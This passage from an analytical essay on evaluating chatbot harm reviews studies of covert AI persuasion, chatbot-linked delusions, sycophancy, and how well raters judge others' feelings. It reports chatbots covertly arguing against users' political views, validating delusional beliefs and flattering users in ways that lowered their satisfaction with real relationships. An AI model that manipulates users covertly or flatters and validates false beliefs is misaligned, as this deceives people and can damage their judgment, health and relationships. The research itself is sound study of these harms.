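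A forecast can also fail because the dangerous conversation rarely happens. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

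The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the campaign would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the conversation would shift it by about 21.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40 percent of the group never saw them. Those who did changed their minds far less than people in the open conversation. A rater shown one of the persuasive replies could have correctly judged it slanted and still greatly overestimated its effect.

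People in this study's covert group trusted their chatbot as much as others did, but on five-point scales they rated it 0.12 points more biased and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Differences that small appear only in averages over many users. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

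It is hard to say who was harmed. The chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so it can't have pushed both groups towards the worse opinion. If both groups lost anything, it was probably some control over how they formed their views. Velez and colleagues also warn that small shifts could matter in a close election, and the harm would then fall on people who had never used the chatbot.

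Hateful text may also affect bystanders by changing how its readers respond to other people. For *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 30 Polish adults. Half read hostile online comments about Arab and Muslim migrants, and half read comments on other topics, some of which were also rude. Everyone then read stories about Polish and Arab characters, some of whom were in physical pain.

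Among participants who had read hate speech, a brain region associated with understanding other people's perspectives was less active during the painful stories than during the painless ones. The group that had read the other comments showed no such difference. The characters' ethnicity did not affect the results, which suggests a general dulling of the response to others' pain rather than hostility towards one ethnic group. Yet when participants rated their own empathy from 1 to 4, the averages were 3.23 after hate speech and 3.55 after the other comments, a gap that could easily be chance.

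This might be an effect that readers can't report, but the evidence is weak. With 15 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference in self-rated empathy, and the ratings differed in the same direction as the scans. Brain regions associated with sharing another person's pain showed no significant difference between the groups. Pluta and colleagues did not test whether anyone became less helpful or how long the effect lasted, so we can't conclude that reading the comments set back anyone's interests.

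### Reports of delusions

Users' own reports are hardest to rely on as evidence of harm when a chatbot may have contributed to a delusion. People who believe they have made a great discovery, or that a chatbot has become conscious and chosen them, may value the conversations more than anything else in their lives.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of clinically experienced raters coded each account, and another rater settled their disagreements. The results contain two sets of percentages that are easy to confuse:

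| | Accounts on which the two raters agreed | Accounts finally coded as showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional beliefs | 70.8% | 102 of 185 (55.1%) |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 73.5% | 59 of 185 (31.9%) |

The 73.5 percent figure therefore describes the raters, not how often chatbots encouraged people's beliefs. Validation appeared in 49.0 percent of the 102 accounts with clear delusions. Agreement between raters was only moderate (kappa was 0.52 on both questions), as one might expect when they diagnose a stranger from a short written account.

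These figures do not show how common such cases are among chatbot users, because people contacted the group to report harm. They also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. About a third of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and some of these people might have become ill anyway.

The accounts show why an evaluator might want to ask someone other than the user. Reports of lost insight, meaning that people no longer recognized they were ill, were 38 percentage points more common in accounts from relatives and others than in first-hand ones, and reports of social isolation were 54 points more common. One explanation is that people in the middle of a delusion can't see these changes in themselves. Morrin and colleagues also point out that relatives may write mainly about the most severe cases. But some consequences don't depend on anyone's insight, such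 as the lost jobs mentioned in 31 accounts and the deaths by suicide described in four.

### Harm that people feel later

Defenders of the experience view can accept much of this evidence. The wrong medicine eventually makes the patient ill, and losing a job or a marriage hurts. Defenders can say that these outcomes are harmful because they cause suffering, and that evaluators who ask users to rate a reply straight away are asking too early.

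*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. For three weeks, people discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. This difference in experience is small, but ratings of the chatbot alone would not have shown it.

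But the participants couldn't have reported this harm themselves. Someone who finds an evening with friends slightly dull can't know that it would have been more enjoyable after three weeks with another chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues could detect the effect only because they had randomly assigned people to different chatbots. So even if harm consists entirely of experience, a first-person report may not reveal it, because the person experiences only one of the outcomes being compared.

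Nagel's betrayed man is a harder case for the experience view, since he never suffers later either. A defender can reply that real betrayals nearly always have effects, because false friends don't help when someone is ill. On this view, the story troubles us because we expect such effects. This reply is plausible for most betrayals, but it doesn't explain why people would still mind if they were sure there would be no effects.

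Death raises the same problem, and safety evaluators can't set it aside. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose and the patient dies painlessly in their sleep, the patient has no later suffering to report. To count the death as a harm to the patient, a defender of the experience view has to include the good experiences the patient would otherwise have had. The patient never had those experiences, so the defender also relies on a counterfactual comparison.

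## How well outsiders judge what other people feel

If harm depends on what the user felt, the user is the obvious person to ask about the driving-test remark. Evaluators usually can't, so they ask someone else to judge the reply. That judgment is a good substitute for the user's own answer only if people are fairly good at working out what others feel. Researchers can test this by asking the person and an outsider the same question and comparing their answers. They have often done this with pain, and more recently with the emotions in social media posts and people's opinions of chatbots.

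### Emotions in other people's posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from the 123 Americans who had written them. (The lead author is not the Li of *PLURIHARMS*.) For each post, the writer ticked every emotion it expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six other people then labelled the post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

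The researchers scored the outsiders with a measure called F1, which combines two kinds of success. Suppose authors marked 100 posts as joyful, and raters marked 60 posts as joyful and were right about 30 of them. The raters' precision is 30/60, or 0.5, and their recall is 30/100, or 0.3. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

A score of 1 would mean that the raters picked exactly the posts the authors picked. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group of outsiders, calculated the scores for each emotion, and averaged them:

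| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Even people similar to the author missed about 70% of the emotions the author had marked. Similarity helped only a little, and less for individual raters (0.30 against 0.28) than for majority votes. The models did better because they missed fewer emotions, but the emotions they named were correct no more often than those named by similar people. Some of their lead may come from the voting, since three people choosing from a long list often won't agree on any emotion, and the models tended to agree with each other more.

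Outsiders did well when a post contained a word like "happy" or a phrase like "thank you". They did badly with posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed very emotional. Li and colleagues suspected that some authors had labelled carelessly, but kept the labels because nobody could check them against what the authors had felt.

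These scores don't directly measure how badly people judge feelings, because the posts' writers labelled the emotions their posts expressed, and someone can write a cheerful post while feeling miserable. Li and colleagues also consider outside labels suitable for detecting toxicity, where researchers benefit from a range of readers' perceptions. That is reasonable if "toxic" describes how readers in general see a text. But outside labels don't help an evaluator find out whether a particular user felt humiliated, which is as private as the dove owner's love.

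A harm rater also has less evidence than these outsiders, who read the person's own words. The rater mostly reads words addressed to that person. But deciding whether a reply would upset someone is simpler than choosing among 27 emotions.

People seem to judge others' feelings better when they have a fuller account. To test language models, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 true stories about recent emotional events for *CAREBench*. For 500 of the stories, they had five outsiders read each one and try to put themselves in the storyteller's place. Storytellers reported some negative emotion in 77 percent of the stories, and outsiders did in 77 percent of their readings. But outsiders rated negative feelings as slightly less intense and listed fewer emotions overall. They mentioned most emotions less often than the storytellers did, but a few, such as loneliness and guilt, more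 often.

The two percentages could match even if outsiders missed negative emotion in some stories and imagined it in others, just as misses and false alarms can cancel out in a harm score. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz (2025)* compares individual answers, using customer-service chats in which participants reported their own emotions and three outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement between participants and outsiders averaged only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa.

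How agitated someone feels may be especially hard to infer. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how well models trained on observers' labels predicted speakers' own reports. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was and about 0 for how agitated or calm the speaker felt. Their scores for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered to the speaker personally. An evaluator might therefore learn more from conversations about real driving tests than from invented ones. Such a model could still fail to distinguish a furious user from a quietly hopeless one, though a human listener might do better.

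### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Participants in these studies weren't asked about harm. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) did ask about it in *Just a strange pic*, but they compared people's own reactions with their guesses about other people's. In their study, 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts for harm to themselves and harm to others. The design matches that of Rastogi and colleagues, who also helped write this paper, so the two papers almost certainly analyse the same ratings and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

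Seventy-nine percent of raters gave a higher average score for harm to others than for harm to themselves, 11 percent did the reverse, and 10 percent gave the same average for both. The gap was usually modest. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 for themselves and 1.21 for others. About a quarter of all raters scored harm to others more than half a point higher on average.

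The percentage alone doesn't show that any rater was wrong, because most people can be less sensitive than the average. Suppose 79 people on a panel of 100 would rate an image 0 and the other 21 would rate it 4. The average is 0.84, so the 79 are right to say that other people, on average, find the image more harmful than they do.

The average scores are better evidence. Let s_j be how harmful rater j finds an image, and suppose there are n raters. If rater i has the rest of the panel in mind and guesses perfectly, i's answer about others should be

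o_i = (sum of s_j for every rater except i) / (n − 1)

Each rater's own score appears in the answers of the n − 1 other raters. When we add up all the answers and divide by n, the n − 1 cancels, and the average answer about others equals the average answer about oneself:

average of o = average of s

In the example, the 21 sensitive people would say that others mind less than they do, which exactly balances the 79. But in Wang and colleagues' results, the averages for others are about 0.3 points higher. If the "others" resemble the panel, and the raters described their own reactions accurately, then as a group they overestimated how much other people mind.

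Similarly, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison argued in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983) that people expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves, and that they may act on this expectation, for example by supporting censorship. Davison was writing about influence rather than offence, but the same habit could lead safety raters who imagine how strangers would react to flag images that hardly anybody minds.

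The conclusion doesn't follow if raters were thinking of more vulnerable people, and many clearly were. One wrote that an image could be traumatic for women who had experienced sexual harassment at work, and another worried about people who had lived through the September 11 attacks. Few such people may have been on the panel, especially since the researchers warned volunteers about upsetting content beforehand. If so, the panel's average reaction doesn't show how those people would react, and the higher scores for others could be correct.

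The instructions encouraged raters to think this way by asking how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find the image. A rater could reasonably take that phrase to mean the most sensitive person likely to see the image, who will nearly always mind it more than the rater does. Some raters may also have understated their own reactions because they didn't want to seem easily upset.

The gap between the two scores was 0.34 for White raters and 0.14 for Black raters, mainly because Black raters reported more harm to themselves. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the groups were imagining different people or making different assumptions about the same people. Women also had a smaller gap than men. This hardly changed when the researchers left out 350 sexual or gender-related images, so women weren't simply reacting to pictures of women.

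One image suggests how wrong outsiders can be. Its prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, and every Black rater labelled the image safe while every other rater labelled it unsafe. A panel without Black members would have unanimously labelled it unsafe. The researchers chose this case because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

Evaluators could remove much of the ambiguity by specifying whose reactions raters should predict. For example, they could ask "How harmful would the other people on this panel find it?" and check the answers against the panel's reactions. If they are worried about survivors of harassment, they could ask raters to predict how survivors would react, and then ask some survivors.

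### Pain, where patients set the standard

Medicine has the most experience comparing outsiders' judgments with people's own reports. Pain is as private as humiliation, and the guidelines of the International Association for the Study of Pain treat the patient's own report as the standard. But nurses and doctors have to estimate pain for patients who are unconscious, confused or very young. Researchers can test how accurate such estimates are by studying patients who can also report their own pain.

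In *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients*, Ahlers, van Gulik and colleagues (2008) compared how 75 patients in a Dutch intensive care unit rated their own pain, from 0 to 10, with how their nurses rated it. The hospital regarded a score of 4 or more as unacceptable pain. Patients gave scores that high 33 percent of the time, and nurses did so 18 percent of the time. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.55, and the nurse's score was within one point of the patient's 73 percent of the time.

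Two researchers also rated each patient after watching for about a minute. Across all 113 patients, including those who couldn't answer, the researchers were within one point of each other 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. But they were within one point of the patient only 58 percent of the time, and their scores correlated with patients' scores at just 0.38. Anyone who saw only the researchers' scores would have thought they were accurate. The two invented raters described earlier had the same problem, since they agreed with each other but missed most of the recipients' distress.

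Nurses probably did better than the researchers because they had spent hours with the patients. A person who rates one chatbot reply and moves on to the next is more like the researchers.

A much larger study, *Health care providers underestimate symptom intensities of cancer patients* (Laugsand, Sprangers and colleagues, 2010), compared symptom ratings by 1,933 patients in 11 European countries with ratings by the nurses or doctors treating them. Patients reported moderate or severe pain in 67 percent of cases, while staff reported it in 47 percent. The gap for depression was similar, at 31 percent against 17 percent. When the two pain ratings differed by at least two steps on the four-step scale, the staff rating was nearly always lower.

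Some of this gap may come from the questionnaires. Patients described the past week and staff described the past 24 hours, so a patient whose pain had eased by the day of the survey could report more pain than staff did without the two disagreeing. The questionnaires also worded the response options differently. A patient who chose "quite a bit" counted as having moderate pain, but staff might have called the same pain mild.

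Outsiders did much better in Başoğlu, Selvi Can and colleagues' *Underestimating Children's Self-reported Pain* (2025). Two hours after surgery, 172 children aged 7 to 18 in Ankara rated their pain, and a parent and a nurse each rated it separately. Parents left the room while their child answered. Agreement with the children's ratings was about 0.90 for parents and about 0.85 for nurses, where 1 is perfect. The nurses still rated the pain lower than the children did.

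It isn't clear why agreement was so much higher than in the Dutch study. The researchers had explained the scales to everyone beforehand, everyone knew what operation the child had just had, and the operations ranged from minor to major. This kind of agreement score tends to be higher when patients differ a lot, because it is easier to tell a child in great pain from one in very little than to distinguish two children in moderate pain. For the same reason, raters would get higher agreement scores on chatbot replies that ranged from weather reports to death threats than on replies that were more alike.

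Parents seem to find long-lasting pain somewhat harder to judge. In Hanania, Edwards George and colleagues' *Agreement between child self-report and parent-proxy report for functioning* (2024), 127 children with chronic pain and their parents rated how much the pain interfered with the children's daily lives. Their scores correlated at 0.73. The parents' scores were lower on average, though the paper's statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether that difference was more than chance.

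All these comparisons assume that the patient is right, but patients can make mistakes too. Ahlers and colleagues note that people may understate their pain because of their culture or surroundings. If so, nurses underestimate it by even more than the measured difference. Başoğlu and colleagues checked that each child was complaining about the site of the operation, because they worried that children might count discomfort from a drip or a blood pressure cuff. Such a child does feel discomfort and is mistaken only about the cause. A user who feels awful after the driving-test remark could similarly blame the chatbot for a feeling that mostly came from failing the test.

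People also use scales differently. If a patient rates an ache 5 out of 10 and the nurse rates it 3, they may agree on what the ache is like and disagree only about which number fits. A nurse who has seen hundreds of patients after heart surgery may reserve the high numbers for worse cases. Nobody can settle this by examining the patient. Ahlers and colleagues say that no objective measure of pain intensity exists, though researchers have looked for physiological ones.

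Self-reports are also missing for many of the people who matter most. In Laugsand and colleagues' study, 356 patients answered less than half of the questionnaire, and about half of these patients were too ill to answer more. Chatbot studies could have a similar gap if the most upset users leave before anyone asks how they feel.

Clinicians know about these problems and still prefer the patient's report when they can get one. That preference makes sense even if patients are sometimes wrong, because patients have information about their own pain that staff lack, and staff mostly err in the same direction. For the same reasons, evaluators have good reason to ask users about distress, though they don't have to accept every answer.

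However, evaluators can't simply apply a correction from medicine to image ratings. Hospital staff tend to underestimate pain, whereas people rating images thought the images would bother others more than they bothered the raters themselves. The tasks also differ, since a nurse judges a patient who is present and an image rater imagines strangers. The direction of error may also depend on the feeling being judged. Laugsand and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff underestimated physical symptoms but overestimated anxiety, depression and distress. In their own study, however, staff underestimated depression too.

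### Whether people liked the chatbot

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) compared how users and outsiders rated the quality of chatbot conversations. Crowdworkers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In half, the user described an emotional experience, and in the other half the chatbot explained a topic such as the history of the piano. Users rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Three outsiders then read 96 of the conversations and rated them as if they had been the users.

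Users' and outsiders' preference ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 for emotional conversations, which could easily be chance, and 0.35 for informational ones. One user, excited about moving out west, gave the conversation the lowest possible preference score, while outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

Yet the average scores for the emotional conversations were almost identical, at 3.47 for users (across all 157 conversations) and 3.50 for outsiders (across 50). The outsiders could barely tell which conversations the users had enjoyed, but an evaluator who compared only the averages would think they were excellent judges.

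Outsiders may give more useful answers about things they can see. In the informational conversations, their ratings of how consistent the chatbot was correlated at 0.47 with how much users liked the conversation, compared with 0.35 for their ratings of how much they would have liked it themselves. With only 46 conversations, the difference could be due to chance, but it would be easy to test again.

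Outsiders also disagreed with each other about these conversations, which limits how well any one of them can match the user. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rate 18 qualities from the point of view of the person looking for a film. The researchers then calculated the reliability of the ratings (the share of their variation that isn't error).

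If rating errors are random, the correlation between outsiders' ratings and users' own answers can't be higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

Applying this to their results gives the following limits:

| | Reliability, one rater | Limit | Reliability, average of about five | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
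| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

So even if users could report their sense of rapport perfectly, one outsider's rating could correlate with those reports at no more than about 0.39. Averaging five outsiders' ratings raises this limit substantially, but their accuracy may be far below it because all five can share the same wrong impression. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people in the conversations, and they say the assumption that outsiders can infer users' perceptions from a transcript is largely untested. They found that raters' answers about satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system again largely reflected one general impression.

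Even experts agree more about some qualities of a supportive reply than about others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts judge 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The experts agreed well about how much practical advice a reply gave (median kappa 0.77), but much less about whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings (0.29). Agreement was generally higher when the wording contained clear signs of the quality being judged. But even high agreement doesn't show how supported the person with the problem felt.

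Outsiders seem more useful for comparing whole systems. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen (2026)* reviews studies in which outsiders rated emotional support from AI as better than support from humans, and later studies in which the people receiving the support did the same. Outsiders' ratings might therefore correctly show which of two chatbots people find more supportive, even if outsiders often misjudge individual users. This works only if their mistakes don't favour one chatbot.

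Knowing more about the user doesn't always help either, at least when the outsider is a language model. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict which parts of a personalized research report its user would like. They had examples to learn from and the same material as the user, including relevant papers. None did better than always guessing "liked", which would have been right for two-thirds of the test items.

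### The comparison nobody has made for harm

No published study seems to include both recipients' reports of whether AI replies hurt them and outsiders' harm ratings of the same replies. Wang and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found images, but the raters hadn't requested the images for themselves. Morrin and colleagues asked relatives and others how a chatbot user's emotions or behaviour had changed and what type of harm had resulted, but did not pair these accounts with the same users' own.

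The nearest evidence concerns messages written by people. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection (2023)* describes a cyberbullying study that compared labels from the people who wrote the posts with labels from outsiders. The outsiders applied the labels more cautiously and were more likely to miss implicit references to bullying. If the same is true of chatbot output, outside raters would miss veiled insults more often than open ones. This would matter more as companies train chatbots not to use slurs and threats, because a larger share of the remaining insults would be veiled.

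A direct comparison would be expensive, partly because most replies don't upset anyone. Suppose 5 percent of replies hurt the people who receive them, and researchers want to know what share of those replies outsiders recognize. A study of 1,000 users with one reply each would contain about 50 hurtful replies. If outsiders recognized half of them, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14

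The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the researchers would need about 384 hurtful replies, which would require nearly 7,700 users. They would need fewer users if they chose conversations in which hurtful replies are more common, such as those about recent failures or arguments, but they would then learn less about ordinary use.

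## What disagreement and inconsistency between ratings show

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate the harm of the chatbot's remark about the driving test on a scale from 0 to 100. Ana gives it 80 and Ben gives it 20. When they rate it again a month later, they might give the same scores, or Ana might give it 20 and Ben 80.

Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, rate the same output twice, and their first scores average 50 and differ by 60 points. They have a stable disagreement only if they repeat those scores in the second round. If they swap scores instead, an evaluator who reported after the first round that readers were divided would have mistaken two passing reactions for two points of view.

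Evaluators seldom find out which it is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the datasets that developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Bai and colleagues used.)

With many raters, a second round lets evaluators estimate how much of the disagreement is stable. Assume that each rating is the rater's settled view of a reply plus a momentary fluctuation, and that fluctuations in the two rounds are unrelated. Let τ² be the variance of the settled views and σ² the variance of the fluctuations. The variance of a single round is τ² + σ², and the correlation between the two rounds is

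r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If each round of ratings has a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points) and the two rounds correlate at 0.75, stable differences account for 300 of that variance and fluctuations between rounds for the other 100. With only one round, we could calculate the total variance but not how much comes from each source.

If the second round comes too soon, raters may repeat what they remember, which makes r too high. If it comes much later, some may have changed their minds for good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats, and preferably repeating them in a separate session.

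Repeating questions is a poor way to get a more precise average, though. If n raters each rate a reply m times, the variance of the average is

τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

With the figures above, the average has a standard error of 5.8 points if 12 people each rate once, and 9.1 points if four people each rate three times. An evaluator who only wants the average should therefore recruit more people rather than collect repeat ratings. Repeat ratings are useful for finding out how much of the spread comes from disagreement between people and how much from each person's inconsistency.

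The meaning of a changed answer also depends on the question. If a reply has one true level of harm, Ana's ratings of 80 and 20 can't both be right. But if she was asked how much the remark upset her, both may be accurate, since she might have failed a test of her own on the morning of the first round. A changed first-person report is therefore not necessarily false, though it does show that one report is a weak guide to how the same person will react next time.

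### Where a rating comes from

Chew and colleagues, whose starting point is the formula Y = μ + ε, split the error ε into three parts. The rating that rater i gives item j on occasion t becomes

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true value. The item's difficulty, β_j, affects everyone, as when a sentence is ambiguous. The rater's tendency, ρ_i, is a lasting habit such as strictness, or a lasting lack of expertise. The last term, σ_ijt, covers tiredness, distraction and anything else that may be different tomorrow. (When raters choose between labels instead of giving a number, the sum determines how likely they are to choose the right label.)

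Suppose the driving-test remark has a true harmfulness of 50, and most people underrate it by 10 because it sounds like a joke. Ana is strict (+30) and irritable that day (+10), so she says 80. Ben is lenient (−15) and in a slightly generous mood (−5), so he says 20. A month later, the +30 and the −15 should remain, but the +10 and the −5 will have changed.

Repeated ratings can separate a rater's tendency from momentary error, but not μ_j from β_j. Those two always appear as a sum, so an error that every rater shares still goes undetected.

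In Chew and colleagues' version with a separate truth for each rater, that truth is

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

The new term, δ_ij, is rater i's lasting departure from the shared view of item j. It brings perspectivism into a measurement model while still allowing for rater mistakes. In one example, two raters stick to opposite opinions about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each is right by their own standard. In another, two raters both find sarcasm offensive, but one keeps missing it and marks "Whatever you say, boss" as inoffensive. That rater is wrong by their own standard, and would presumably admit it if someone pointed out the sarcasm.

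### A test for one truth or several

Chew and colleagues look at whose answers each annotator accepts to find out which version suits a task. They used a dataset of 500 items on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. None of the items concern harm. Four annotators labelled the items and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

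If there is one truth and some items are simply hard, acceptance should depend mostly on the item. If the annotators have different truths, it should depend on the people, and certain pairs should keep accepting or rejecting each other's answers. The researchers estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in acceptance:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Which item it was | 0.94 |
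| Who judged the label | 1.16 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |
| The particular pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single truth, but the figures look more like a mixture of the two. They had said that with individual truths, the variances for writers and pairings would be much larger than the variance for items. Instead, the variance for items is about four times the variance for pairings, and the variance for writers is almost zero. The variance for judges is the largest, but that could mean only that some people are harder to satisfy. Also, in four of the 16 pairings, annotators judged their own labels, which people probably accept more readily.

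A separate result fits the idea of individual truths better. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. The annotators seem to have disagreed with each other but stood by their own readings, as Ana and Ben do when they repeat their scores. However, the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which could explain part of both results.

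With only four annotators, all these estimates are uncertain. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may keep agreeing because they share a crude rule of thumb or the same training, so consistent agreement within groups of annotators doesn't prove that several answers are correct. The test would suit harm ratings well, but somebody would have to collect reasons and arrange a second round.

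### Stable differences between raters

Researchers without a second round of ratings can still look for stable differences between people by checking whether each person departs from the average in the same way on different items. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) does this for emotions. Each participant judged 30 scenarios on up to 17 aspects of how a person might appraise them. The researchers randomly split each participant's scenarios in half and compared the participant's departures from the consensus in the two halves. These departures correlated at 0.659, but at roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities.

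Something about these people carried over from one scenario to another. It could be how they understand emotions, or only a habit of choosing high numbers. Because both halves of each participant's answers came from one task, a mood that lasted through the task would also look like a stable difference.

*PLURIHARMS* provides similar evidence about harm. Li and colleagues had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts, then gave a language model, GPT-4.1, 100 of one person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's other 50 ratings. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when they gave it the whole panel's average ratings instead. Knowing how someone rated some prompts therefore helps to predict their other ratings, which wouldn't happen if disagreement were all momentary error.

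In another version, the model first wrote a description of the person's values and based its predictions on that. Those predictions were off by 23.3 points, more than when the model saw the ratings themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that the descriptions miss some of what drives people's judgements. A description of values would probably miss how a person uses numbers. For example, someone who never goes above 70 will be easier to predict from their ratings, whatever their values are.

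Raters' backgrounds explain only a little of their disagreement. Age, politics, education, experience of online abuse and other traits accounted for 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings when considered separately, and 6.9 percent when the researchers also considered combinations of traits. The prompt's topic accounted for 27.3 percent. Raters who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. A company that recruits a panel with the right mix of ages and political views will therefore capture only a small part of the differences among raters.

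The largest panel rating chatbot conversations is in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 123 Americans to each rate all 350 conversations in one of its two collections, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. It then dropped 19 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60 percent were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

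Larger panels estimate the population's view much more precisely. If half of all possible raters would call a conversation unsafe, the share who do so in a random panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 104 raters, the standard error is about 5 points. A 60 to 40 percent split among 104 raters is therefore fairly good evidence of how the population would divide, while a three-to-two vote is very weak evidence.

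But while a large panel's ratings give an estimate of how raters split, they don't show why. Raters in the DICES study answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". If a rater clicked "yes" by mistake 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistaken "yes" in 16 answers would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. Two raters could also agree that a conversation was unsafe for unrelated reasons. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

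One comparison is hard to explain as rater error. Company safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on about 34 percent of them. In 30 percent of all conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4 percent. Momentary slips among 104 people would be unlikely to push the majority in one direction so often. The experts also write guidelines for raters, so they and the crowd were probably applying different standards.

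Experts don't always share a standard with each other either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated chatbot replies about mental health. Only about 27 percent of the variance in their ratings came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from disagreement and error. The experts agreed less than they would have by chance on how well the replies handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers, because when one gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. Momentary error alone should lower agreement to about chance, not well below it. The paper attributes the pattern to different clinical schools of thought. If that is right, the experts would give much the same conflicting scores a second time.

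(Researchers can divide up the disagreement between machines in the same way. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of language model as judge accounts for 43.8 percent of the variance in scores on one safety test.)

### Answers without opinions

When Ana and Ben swap scores, the simplest explanation is carelessness, but survey research suggests others. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that, on some issues, people's answers were only weakly related to those they had given in an earlier interview. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Offering an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

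Rating forms that demand a number for every item encourage non-attitudes, because a rater with no feeling or opinion about a reply may still have to move a slider to reach the next item. The DICES form let raters answer "unsure", but few of the overall ratings were "unsure". Either most raters had a view or, like people in surveys, they preferred not to admit they lacked one.

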